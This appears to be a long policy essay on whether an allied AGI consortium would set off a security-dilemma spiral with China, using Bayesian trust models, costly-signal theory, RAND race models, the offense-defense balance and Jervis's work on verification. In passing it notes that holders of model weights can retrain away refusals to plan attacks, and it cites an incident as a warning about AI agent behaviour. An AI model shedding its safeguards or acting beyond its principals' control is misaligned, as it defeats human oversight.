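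Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that Beijing starts out 70 percent sure that the allies are security seekers. It thinks greedy states would form an exclusive project with probability 0.95, and security seekers with probability 0.70, because they too might want a lead for the sake of caution. In 1,000 such situations, the allies would be security seekers in 700 and form the project in 490 of those. They would be greedy in the other 300 and form it in 285. Security seekers would therefore account for 490 of the 775 projects, so if the allies form one, Beijing's trust falls to 0.63.

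This small drop matters if the threshold is 0.67, because Beijing would have held back before the announcement but now competes, even though the allies may be security seekers.

Now suppose the allies offer to let China inspect the project, and that 60 percent of security seekers but only 15 percent of greedy states would make this offer. That leaves 294 groups of security seekers and about 43 greedy ones, so trust rises to 0.87, which is above the threshold of 0.67 but below the threshold of 0.92. To reach 0.92, the allies would need an offer that security seekers were about seven times as likely to make as greedy states, instead of four times.

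If Beijing expected an inspection offer and none came, it would treat that as evidence too, and its trust would fall from 0.63 to 0.45. It would then compete even if a secure nuclear force had lowered the threshold to 0.50.

The result depends heavily on how likely Beijing thinks security-seeking democracies are to leave China out. If it thought only 30 percent of security seekers would form an exclusive project, the announcement alone would cut its trust from 0.70 to 0.42. If it thought security seekers and greedy states were equally likely to form one, the announcement would not change its trust.

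A consortium could also raise the threshold, because China stands to lose more by restraining itself alone when the allies' expected lead is larger. If a larger expected lead lowered *S* from 0 to −1, the threshold would rise from 0.67 to 0.75 while Beijing's trust was falling.

### Fear without misperception

Butterfield and Jervis explained spirals largely by leaders' failure to see how they look to others. In a 1997 article on the spiral model, Kydd showed that a buildup can frighten a rival even if nobody is biased. In the example above, Beijing reasons correctly and allows for the possibility that peaceful states would form the project, but its trust still falls.

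Kydd also found that weak states, and states that an arms race or a war would hurt especially badly, are the most likely to hold back to show they are peaceful. If this applies to AI, a rich consortium that could afford a race would be less likely to send this signal than a poorer rival.

Kydd's 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, adds uncertainty about what each side believes about the other. Two security seekers who reason correctly can still end up in a spiral, but spirals that involve at least one greedy state are far more likely because evidence, on average, moves beliefs toward the truth. Kydd thinks this fits the early Cold War, when, in his view, a security-minded and initially fairly trusting United States faced a suspicious and possibly expansionist Soviet Union. Jervis came to a similar view. The history can only illustrate the theory, since the models can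 fit almost any behavior given suitable beliefs and preferences.

### Costly signals

A greedy government can declare peaceful aims as easily as a security seeker can, so declarations reveal little. A costly signal is an action that a state with hostile aims would be less willing to take. Even a large sacrifice reveals nothing about a state's aims if both kinds of state would make it equally readily. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

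According to *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020), both kinds of state in Kydd's model lose equally if the other side exploits their restraint, but only the greedy state also gives up a chance to exploit the other side when it shows restraint.

In Kydd's two-round model, states choose whether to compete or show restraint, see what the other did, and then choose again. The first round can have smaller or larger stakes. An experiment by Yoder and Haynes illustrates the payoffs. In the second round, a security seeker earned $1 if both players showed restraint, $0.67 if it alone competed, $0.33 if both competed, and nothing if it alone showed restraint. A greedy player instead earned $1 if it alone competed and $0.67 if both showed restraint, with the other payoffs unchanged. In the first round, all the amounts were multiplied by a number *α*, which set the stakes.

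Suppose security seekers restrain themselves in the first round, and each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is a security seeker. A greedy player could bluff by copying security seekers, which would cost it $0.33*α* whatever the other player did. If the other was a security seeker, the bluff would earn the greedy player $1 in the second round instead of $0.33. The chance of that is one in three, so the average gain is about $0.22, and bluffing pays only if *α* is below two-thirds.

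For a security seeker, restraint in the first round brings the same average gain of $0.22 in the second, because another security seeker will then cooperate. In the first round, restraint loses $0.33*α* two times out of three and gains $0.33*α* the other time, for an average loss of $0.11*α*. Restraint is therefore worth the risk if *α* is below 2. If *α* is between two-thirds and 2, only security seekers restrain themselves in the first round, so anyone who does so reveals that it is a security seeker.

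Kydd concludes that two security seekers can always find a suitable signal, however much they mistrust each other at first. That holds with these payoffs, but it may not help much in practice. If each player sees a one-in-ten chance that the other is a security seeker, *α* has to be between 0.20 and 0.25. A government would have to judge the stakes very accurately to find such a narrow range. It would also need an early step that was small compared with what came later, and the first steps toward AGI may not be small if they could produce a permanent lead.

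Kydd's main historical example is the end of the Cold War, when Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took steps, many of them unilateral, that an expansionist would have avoided. These steps eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers that he was not an expansionist.

A signal meant to build trust among some countries can also damage trust with others. Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, treats NATO's conditions for admitting Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic as a test that committed partners would be more willing to pass. But admitting them damaged trust between NATO and Russia. A consortium could face a similar problem if strict entry rules reassured its members about each other but made the group more threatening to China.

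### A laboratory test

Offensive realists, such as the political scientist John Mearsheimer, doubt that states can reassure each other in this way. They argue that a hostile state can safely fake any signal that a peaceful state can safely send, so governments have to assume the worst about each other's intentions.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. In each game the computer paired two players, secretly made each a security seeker or a greedy player, and told each player the chance that the other was a security seeker (one-third, one-half or two-thirds). The stakes of the first round ranged from a fifth to twice those of the second. After the first round, each player guessed the other's type and said how confident they were.

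The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Security seekers made up less than 60 percent of the players who showed restraint when the first-round stakes were lowest, but nearly 85 percent when the stakes were highest. Players also drew stronger conclusions from restraint when it was riskier. Pairs of security seekers cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been in the middle of the range.

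But the players cooperated much less than the model predicts, and low initial trust mattered more than Kydd expected. Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen favorable conditions. In 14 of their 18 combinations of stakes and trust, every pair of security seekers should have cooperated in the second round. At the lowest level of trust, 60 to 80 percent of these pairs failed to cooperate, even with mid-range stakes.

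Students playing for at most a dollar or two a round are a weak guide to how the leaders of nuclear powers would behave, because those leaders have more information and far more to lose. Still, Yoder and Haynes describe the experiment as a relatively easy test, because the players knew the payoffs and the exact odds. A government knows neither, so it would be risky to assume that one good offer would raise Beijing's trust as much as Bayes' rule implies.

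### RAND's model of an AGI race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each develop AGI at a baseline speed or accelerate by putting less effort into safety. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is less than one-half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI or a great-power crisis.

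If one country accelerates and the other does not, the first gains *(0.5 − x)(A − B)* on average from its better chance of winning, but it also loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is a stag hunt, a coordination game in which mutual restraint is stable once both sides expect it.

For example, let *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × 80 = 24. If the loss from the shared danger is 10, both countries accelerate. If it is 40, each will hold back as long as it trusts the other enough. With RAND's payoffs, the trust threshold is the gain divided by the loss, here 24/40, or 0.60.

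A prisoner's dilemma arises when the prize for coming first is large, accelerating gives a good chance of winning it, and the shared danger is small. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate *A*, *B*, *x* or *c*, and despite their paper's title, they do not claim that a prisoner's dilemma is the more likely case.

Another assumption is that one country's acceleration is enough to impose the full cost *c*, so the other adds no danger by joining in. Joining still improves its chances of winning, so mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium, however large the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. Suppose one racer imposed a cost of 10 on everyone and two racers imposed a cost of 40. A country whose rival accelerated would then do better to hold back, since joining would add 30 to its costs and only 24 to its gains.

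The model also leaves out mistrust about motives. Both countries know all the payoffs and agree about the risks, so neither has to work out whether the other is greedy. Abraham and colleagues leave incomplete information to future work.

In another version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. They can then sustain restraint with a "grim trigger", in which both hold back until one accelerates, and both accelerate from then on. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because a country that has already won can't be punished in later rounds. If progress along the way is worth the same at either speed, restraint is stable in the model when *c* is larger than *(0.5 − x)(A − B)* multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. With a gain of 24 and a danger of 10, restraint can last if that chance is below about 42 percent. Each country would also need to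 be able to detect the other's acceleration.

### When the danger is large enough

In the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, whereas in RAND's model AGI always arrives. If someone builds it, the winner loses control with probability *q*, which is disastrous for both sides. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when *q* is low and a stag hunt when it is higher. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt when *q* reaches 10 percent. The post therefore rejects the claim that *q* would have to be well above 50 percent before an agreement made sense.

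The post is right that the pain of losing does not affect where the change comes, but that pain still raises the trust threshold. With a 20 percent chance of disaster, the post's payoffs give a threshold of 0.44 if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 0.71 if losing is five times as bad. The game is a stag hunt in both cases, but a fearful government might hold back in the first and race in the second.

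Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), another RAND model of the United States and China, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries sabotage each other. Unlike Abraham and colleagues, Root finds that repeated play makes the competition worse. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike also make it worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

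A shared danger helps only if both governments believe in it. Using the earlier numbers, suppose Washington puts the danger of acceleration at 40 and Beijing puts it at 10. Beijing would then accelerate even if it fully trusted the allies, and Washington, expecting this, would accelerate too. Inspecting the consortium would not prevent the race, because the two governments would disagree about how dangerous AGI is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that President Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but cautions that outsiders cannot easily tell how much weight to give this.

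## Whether advanced AI favors attack or defense

A government's trust threshold depends heavily on what it would lose by holding back while its rival raced. For China, that loss depends on what the allies could do to it if they had AGI and it did not. Falling behind would be harmful but survivable if AGI mainly helped countries protect themselves. If AGI mainly helped them attack, China could be at the mercy of whoever had it first.

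### What the balance measures

The offense-defense balance compares the cost of attacking successfully with the cost of defending successfully, given the technology of the time. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $1 billion on its army and an attacker would have to spend $3 billion to beat it, the balance is 3:1. A higher ratio favors the defender, but a rich attacker may still win because it can afford the larger force.

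The security dilemma is worse when attack has the advantage, because each state then needs stronger forces than its rival to feel safe. Suppose two states each have forces worth 100, which can either attack or defend. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, each state could hold off the other with forces worth 34. If one doubled its forces to 200, the other would need only 67, which it already has. Now suppose an attacker can win with forces worth half the defender's. To be safe, each state needs forces worth twice its rival's, which they cannot both have. If one goes to 200, the other has to go to 400. Each also has a reason to strike first.

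A larger advantage for attack may not always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few arms are then enough to deter an attack. A large advantage for attack leaves them worse off than that, because war is likely, but they do worst somewhere between the two extremes.

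### Lieber's objections

The political scientist Keir Lieber doubts that arguments can rely this heavily on the balance. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) reports that Lieber and other critics consider the ratio impossible to measure. Nobody can observe what an attack that never took place would have required. Some scholars instead count more concrete quantities, such as the attacker's casualties for each defender or for each piece of territory gained. Scholars also disagree about whether the balance should reflect technology alone or include geography, diplomacy and domestic politics. The broader version is more realistic, but its critics say it can explain any outcome after the fact.

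Lieber's other objection is that the offense-defense balance has little influence on decisions about war. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) examined railroads, late nineteenth-century artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. He concluded that technology sometimes favors attack or defense, but that leaders' perceptions of such an advantage hardly affect the likelihood of war. According to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of his later book, *War and the Engineers*, he finds that states can use mobility for defense as well as attack, and that attackers can find ways around firepower. In his view, governments respond to opportunities created by the balance of power.

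The reviewer replies that Lieber separates equipment from the organization and doctrine that make it useful. Germany's success with tanks in 1940 followed years of reorganization and experiment. Power is also hard to measure, since it depends on skill, geography and domestic unity. Other scholars think perceptions were crucial in 1914. Machine guns and barbed wire had made attack much harder, but Van Evera argues that a "cult of the offensive" had convinced European leaders that it had become easier.

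Blagden takes a position between the two camps. He thinks the offense-defense balance does not make states hostile, but does affect whether a state with some other reason to attack will do so, because such a state attacks only if it expects to succeed with acceptable losses. If Lieber is right, Beijing would care much more about how powerful the consortium was than about whether AGI favored attack, but if Blagden is right, it would care about both.

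### How the balance can change with scale

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the balance for a given technology can change as both sides invest more, though most accounts treat it as fixed. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because the attacker can go through the gap, so doubling its length to close the gap makes it far more than twice as valuable.

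Their main example is the search for flaws in software. A "zero day" is a flaw that the software's makers and users do not know about. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, exploited four of them in Windows. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds and repairs *D*. If each side searches independently, the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws:

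*A × (N − D) / N*

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, the attacker and defender find mostly different flaws, so more searching helps the attacker. Later, the defender has found nearly all of them, and little remains to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a front that larger ones can fill.

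The cyber model assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides used similar AI tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automated search for flaws uncertain. In the long run it should favor defense, if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. The model also counts a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, but in practice someone still has to install the patch on every machine.

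A consortium would strengthen only one side, so the assumption of equal effort fits it poorly. Suppose the allies and China use the same software, and each finds 10 of its 100 flaws. Each then has about 9 flaws that the other hasn't found and that it can use in an attack. If the consortium lets the allies find 60 while China still finds 10, the allies will have about 54 usable flaws and China about 4. Even if the allies searched only to repair their own systems, they would also learn how to break into China's.

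Drone swarms might also favor the attacker at first and the defender later as they grow. A large swarm could overwhelm a ship's defenses, so larger swarms on both sides would initially help the attacker. If the defender could fill the surrounding airspace with its own drones, further growth would help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda apply Glaser and Kaufmann's ideas to Taiwan. They find that drones could help Taiwan defend itself by increasing an attacker's losses and complicating the attacker's logistics, but Taiwan would need to buy drones cheaply, keep producing them and adapt its military doctrine.

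When an attacker adds missiles and a defender adds interceptors, only the attacker seems to benefit. Suppose the defender fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. On average, 4 percent of the missiles get through, which is 0.4 missiles if the attacker fires 10 and 40 if it fires 1,000. The defender cannot easily fire many more interceptors at each missile, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe were writing about conventional attacks on a warship, but the same arithmetic is much more worrying for a country trying to protect its cities from nuclear weapons.

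### Four capabilities that AGI might provide

AGI would affect many kinds of conflict at once, so it may have no single offense-defense balance. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller lists four capabilities that advocates of AGI have said it could give a state. He treats all four as hypothetical:

- military and cyber power against which other states could not protect themselves
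- defenses that would make the state invulnerable, especially to a large nuclear attack
- explosive economic growth
- tools for manipulating and "reprogramming" a rival's political system

Unstoppable offensive power would threaten China even if the allies intended it only as a deterrent, because China's safety would depend entirely on their continued goodwill.

James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection, doubts that AGI would bring such power on the battlefield. An army has to cross ground to take territory, and better surveillance and targeting would make this more dangerous. He guesses that AGI would favor defense in conventional war once more than one state had it. He is less confident about a period when only one side has it, which a consortium with a large lead would create. A state that could clear its own systems of intruders while disabling its rival's command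 and communications could attack much more effectively, at least for a while.

A working missile shield is the clearest case of a defense that threatens a rival. At present, the United States has to be careful with China because China could respond to an attack by destroying American cities. If an American shield stopped almost every Chinese missile, Washington could threaten or attack China with much less to fear. The shield would not need to be able to attack anything, because the United States already has missiles that can reach China.

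American leaders might sincerely want only to protect their citizens and find it hard to see why anyone would object. Russia's behavior suggests how a rival might respond. Fearon notes that Russian worries about American missile defenses and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty seem to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that bypasses missile defenses.

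Economic growth is less directly threatening. A richer alliance could spend more on weapons or on hospitals, and China could not tell in advance which it would choose. Growth is also the easiest of the four to share, and MacAskill's plan offers outsiders some of the profits. Fearon thinks even enormous growth would give the allies little power to conquer a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

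Tools for political manipulation could be defensive. A system that only detected foreign propaganda would do little harm to a rival. But knowing what persuades people can also help a state run campaigns abroad, and the Chinese Communist Party restricts what its citizens can read partly because it fears such campaigns. Amodei's call for democracies to undermine autocracies from within would do little to ease that fear. Fearon considers it fanciful that AGI could bring huge majorities around to one view. He expects it to cause more distrust and division instead, as he says social media already does in democracies.

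### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to end any country's vulnerability to nuclear attack. He starts from a point that the strategist Thomas Schelling made in the 1960s. Before nuclear weapons, a country generally had to defeat its enemy's army to do enormous harm to the enemy's population. A nuclear-armed country can destroy cities without defeating the enemy's army first.

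Fearon says nuclear weapons turned wars between great powers from wrestling matches into auctions. In a wrestling match, the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. In the auction, each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side that cares more can hold out. This makes conquest very unlikely but does not prevent a crisis over something both sides value highly, such as Taiwan.

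Fearon argues that AGI would change this only if it provided either a first strike that disarmed a nuclear rival or a nearly perfect defense. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and no one could test the whole operation beforehand. For example, if an attack needed 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the attack would succeed only 37 percent of the time. The target could use decoys to lower the odds further. Fearon cites work by Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be impossible for any computer.

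Attacking the rival's communications would not be enough to end its nuclear threat. Governments already keep their nuclear systems largely disconnected from outside networks and could isolate them further. The damage from a successful cyberattack on the command system would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

A perfect defense would be even harder to achieve, because it would have to stop every method of attack the rival might try. The rival could use missiles that change direction unpredictably, add decoys, or build more missiles. If the shield still stopped them, the rival could send bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them into the defender's country.

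In making this argument, Fearon assumes that AGI must obey the laws of physics and cannot know things for which it has no information. Even a superintelligent computer cannot predict where a general will attack if the general decides by privately tossing a coin. New weapons would still need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. He also assumes that the threatened country would notice the danger and have time to respond. His main exception is mind control. If AGI could reliably manipulate the people who run a nuclear force, his argument would fail, though he thinks nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser problems.

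Someone could always answer that superintelligence would find a way no human can imagine. Fearon replies that if every capability is possible, people can't discuss policy sensibly. He adds that racing would then make little sense, because no country could trust even its own government with such power.

If Fearon is right, China could remain safe from conquest even if the allies built AGI first. But the transition could be dangerous. Fearon accepts that AGI might start a nuclear arms race and make a first strike more likely to succeed, though not certain to. Some of the countermeasures he describes, such as hiding bombs in a rival's cities, would be terrifying. Nuclear weapons also would not protect China from every loss it might fear. It could still fall far behind economically, and Fearon thinks AGI could help one side take marginal territory, depending on how much each side cares about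 it.

### Compounding leads and leaders' beliefs

People who expect AGI to bring decisive superiority often assume that a lead in AI research would compound. Suppose the allies' AI is twice as capable as China's on some measure. If both double in capability every six months, the allies' AI will stay twice as capable. But if AGI does the allies' research and cuts their doubling time to three months, their AI will be eight times as capable as China's after a year. That ratio would keep growing until China's research sped up too.

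This weakens Fearon's assumption that the threatened country would have time to respond. Chinese engineers might need years to build new submarines or missiles, while the allies' AGI might produce new ways of finding them in months. But the allies would also have to build and deploy whatever their AGI designed. Faster research alone would not let them test a first strike, and they would have to be almost certain that no Chinese weapon would survive it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AGI would speed up factories and armies as much as research, which nobody can yet measure.

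Beijing would have to act on its own view of whether advanced AI favors attack or defense, whichever side of the debate was right. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs and expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it arrives or what it can really do. A government that fears a rival will soon be able to launch a disarming first strike could be tempted to use force, even if such a strike is impossible. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage for the first state to reach AGI would itself drive an all-out race.

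Those beliefs could also calm Chinese leaders. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because they expect to copy the technology and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private American company. A consortium under government control would remove some of that doubt.

Lieber's finding that perceptions have little effect on war challenges Mueller. But Lieber studied existing technologies that soldiers could examine, while Beijing would be judging one that no one has used, so his cases are only limited evidence about AGI. In terms of the earlier illustration, a Chinese government that agreed with Fearon might need to be only 50 percent sure of allied restraint before holding back, while one that expected the allied lead to become overwhelming might need to be 92 percent sure.

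### What tests of AI hacking can show

Researchers can measure some of these capabilities directly only in cyber security. The UK government's AI Security Institute and the companies that build AI test how well their systems can find flaws and break into computers. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a warning about how AI agents may behave, but one incident cannot show whether attack has become easier than defense.

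A test that measures only attacking skill cannot show whether advanced AI favors attack or defense, because defenders can use the same AI. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an AI that found 90 of 100 flaws would look more dangerous than one that found 50. But if both sides switched from the weaker AI to the stronger one, the number of usable flaws, which the attacker finds and the defender misses, would fall from 25 to 9. If only the attacker switched, the number would rise to 45. The same test result could therefore mean less danger or more, depending on who had the AI and how quickly defenders repaired their systems.

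Fearon says that a leap in AI's ability to attack should also bring a leap in its ability to find and disable intrusions. He considers the net effect unclear if both sides have AGI. According to a Cato Institute commentary, there is no evidence that attack is the best course in cybersecurity.

It is also hard to infer military power from a successful hack. Breaking into a company's network does not show that an AI could disable an isolated nuclear command system, or that an army could exploit the disruption before the other side recovered. Fearon suggests that cyber weapons could discourage war a little, because if neither side knows whether the other has secretly penetrated its systems, neither can be confident that a complicated attack will work. This depends on the two sides being roughly equal, since if the consortium could secure its networks and China could not, only China would have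 that doubt.

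## Whether Beijing could tell a defensive project from an offensive one

A powerful consortium would worry China less if Chinese leaders could see that it was able to protect the allies but not to attack anyone. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether defensive capabilities can be distinguished from offensive ones, as well as on whether offense or defense has the advantage. He thought being able to distinguish them could do more to relieve the dilemma. Even when defense has the advantage, one state's preparations make its neighbors a little less safe. But if the means of defense differ visibly from the means of attack, a state can protect itself without acquiring anything its neighbors need to fear.

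### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell defense from attack** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

In the doubly dangerous world, a peaceful state has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor, and the safest way to use them may be to strike first. Jervis knew of no case that fitted this description completely, but he thought Europe before 1914 came close.

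If defense has the advantage but defensive weapons are hard to tell from offensive ones, a peaceful state can often settle for a smaller force than its rival's and wait before responding to a buildup. The rival cannot learn much from the kinds of weapons the state buys, but it can learn something from how many. Jervis thought most periods of history were like this, because fortresses usually had armies and mobile guns behind them that could support an attack. The quantity can still mislead, since a frightened state may also want many weapons, and a neighbor that treats it as an aggressor will frighten it further.

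If attack has the advantage but outsiders can recognize the preparations for it, a peaceful state can buy only defenses and watch for states that buy offensive weapons. This is expensive, and if the advantage is large enough, even a peaceful state may decide to strike first. Jervis imagined two nuclear powers that kept their missiles on submarines after submarines had become easy to hunt. Each could show that it was peaceful by not developing the means to hunt the other's submarines. But a government that knew it would never start a war might see no harm in developing them, and this would alarm its rival.

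In the doubly stable world, peaceful states buy defenses, and a state that buys anything else reveals its aggressive aims. Jervis thought Europe could have been in this world before 1914 if its leaders had understood how much machine guns and trenches favored the defense.

When outsiders can tell defense from attack, peaceful states can recognize one another and agree to ban the weapons most useful for attack. They also get warning of aggression if an aggressor cannot hide its preparations and needs a fair amount of time to complete them. Jervis thought this was almost always true of the weapons he knew.

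### Forts and tanks

At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, governments argued over whether offensive weapons could be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought they could not, because a weapon's character depended on "which end of it you are looking at". France's foreign minister thought the only way to tell was by the owner's intentions. That would make the distinction useless to a government trying to work out those intentions. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that practical people could see that many weapons were clearly offensive or clearly defensive, even if they could not say exactly where the line ran.

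Jervis largely agrees with Simon. A fort can keep an enemy out but cannot occupy his country. Most governments at the conferences also accepted that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful for attack. A defender may want tanks too, so Jervis considers whether each side would still need them if the other had none. France would not have needed tanks in 1940 if Germany had lacked them, but Germany would have needed tanks to break through the French lines even if France had none.

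Even a defensive weapon can help an aggressor. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without antiaircraft missiles to cover the battlefield. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would rethink their policies once German forts prevented France from coming to their aid. Similarly, allied defenses against Chinese hacking could worry Beijing if they made it safer for the allies to hack China.

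### Why AI blurs the line

Advanced AI is harder than a tank to classify as offensive or defensive. The same general-purpose model can find flaws in the allies' software or in China's, and can plan the defense of an island or a blockade of one. Its purpose depends on its operators' instructions, which they can change in seconds without moving anything a satellite could photograph. Even if a developer trains a model to refuse to plan attacks, whoever holds the weights can retrain it to comply, and an outsider would not know.

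Jervis's comparison for tanks doesn't help Beijing much either in telling a defensive project from an offensive one. If China had no advanced AI, the allies would need AI less for defense, but they would still want AGI for medicine, industry and science, and so would a greedy alliance. The decision to build AGI is therefore weak evidence of what a government plans to do with it.

AI could also shorten the warning that states get of a rival's rearmament. In a chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that commercial drones quickly became weapons in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. They argue that AI could cut the time for such a conversion from months to hours, because militaries would be retraining software. This is a forecast, and armies would still need missiles, vehicles and trained people. But conversion that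 fast would remove much of the reassurance that Jervis found in the slowness of rearmament.

Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cybersecurity, described a related difficulty in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). Governments break into one another's networks partly for defense. They want to learn what tools a rival is developing and whom it plans to attack, and some of that information is only on the rival's computers. They also want access before a crisis, because gaining it can take months. A government that discovers an intruder can't easily tell whether it came to watch or to prepare an attack, since both require the same access. Buchanan concluded that an intrusion can threaten its target even if the intruder has only defensive aims.

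Jervis noticed a similar problem with submarines. A country that relies on them for deterrence has a defensive reason to study how to find submarines, to learn what its rival might be able to do, but the rival sees a program for finding its own submarines.

The allies would have defensive reasons to spy on Chinese laboratories. MacAskill's plan rewards countries that have verifiably not trained a large model without permission. If Beijing's assurances did not convince the allies, their intelligence agencies would want to check. An intruder that can read the records of a training run may also be able to corrupt the run, so Chinese engineers who found one would have to consider that its purpose was sabotage. After the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, they might not even be sure that anyone had sent it.

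### What an outsider can observe

Beijing could still learn much about the project's size. A large data center is hard to hide from satellites, and orders for chips, transformers and cooling equipment pass through many companies. Suppose a site holds 100,000 chips, each of which performs 10^15 useful operations a second and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The site would draw 150 megawatts. An analyst could roughly estimate that figure from the site's power lines and cooling plant. The site could reach MacAskill's limit of 10^27 operations in about four months.

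The analyst could not tell from the building and its electricity use alone what those operations were for. The machines might be training a new model, or running thousands of copies of an old one to design drugs or search for flaws in Chinese software. The size of the site would not show how capable the model was either, because better training methods produce a more capable model with the same chips.

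The commercial value of data centers makes them still harder to interpret. As Jervis points out, governments find a new railway or port more alarming if it has no commercial use, because the builder must then want it for military reasons. Companies build enormous data centers to sell services, so another one reveals little about the owner's aims. MacAskill intends the consortium to build on a scale that no company would pay for, which would make a commercial motive less plausible.

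Quantity has caused alarm before. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted 70 percent as many heavy cruisers as the United States, and Washington insisted on 60. A Japanese spokesman said the lower ratio would suggest to his countrymen that the Americans wanted to keep the option of attacking. American naval officers privately agreed in part, because they thought it would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters. By the estimate quoted earlier, China has about 20 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States. Unlike cruisers, most of that capacity serves customers, but Chinese officials could still ask why the allies needed to widen the gap.

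Hiring reveals more about a project's purpose than electricity use does. An advertisement for missile engineers would be informative, but a requirement for a security clearance would be less so, because a project that feared only theft would also vet its staff. Contracts are better evidence still, if Beijing can see them. Suppose that 60 percent of greedy alliances but only 20 percent of security-seeking ones would give such a project contracts for offensive weapons. If Beijing could confirm that there were none, its trust would rise from 0.63, where the announcement of a consortium left it in the earlier illustration, to 0.77, above the threshold of 0.67. If greedy alliances would hide half of their contracts, failing to find any would raise Beijing's trust only to 0.66, just below the threshold.

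The claim that a consortium wants its lead so that it can be cautious is also hard to check from outside. A forum post, *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applies the four worlds to AI developers instead of states. In its version, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is putting more effort into safety or into making its models more capable if both kinds of research rely on similar experiments, and the post places AI in the doubly dangerous world. A consortium that paused to test its latest model might keep all its chips busy, so Beijing could mistake the pause for a rush to build a more capable one.

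### Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone"

If Beijing cannot learn enough from outside, it could ask to inspect the project. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines when inspections are likely to work. Nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, yet governments have managed to limit some of it, including nuclear reactors, rockets and warships. Vaynman and Volpe think success depends on what inspectors need to see and what else they would learn.

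They describe a technology by its distinguishability and its integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. When it is low, inspectors have to look closely. Integration is how deeply the technology runs through a country's armed forces and civilian economy. When it is high, a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

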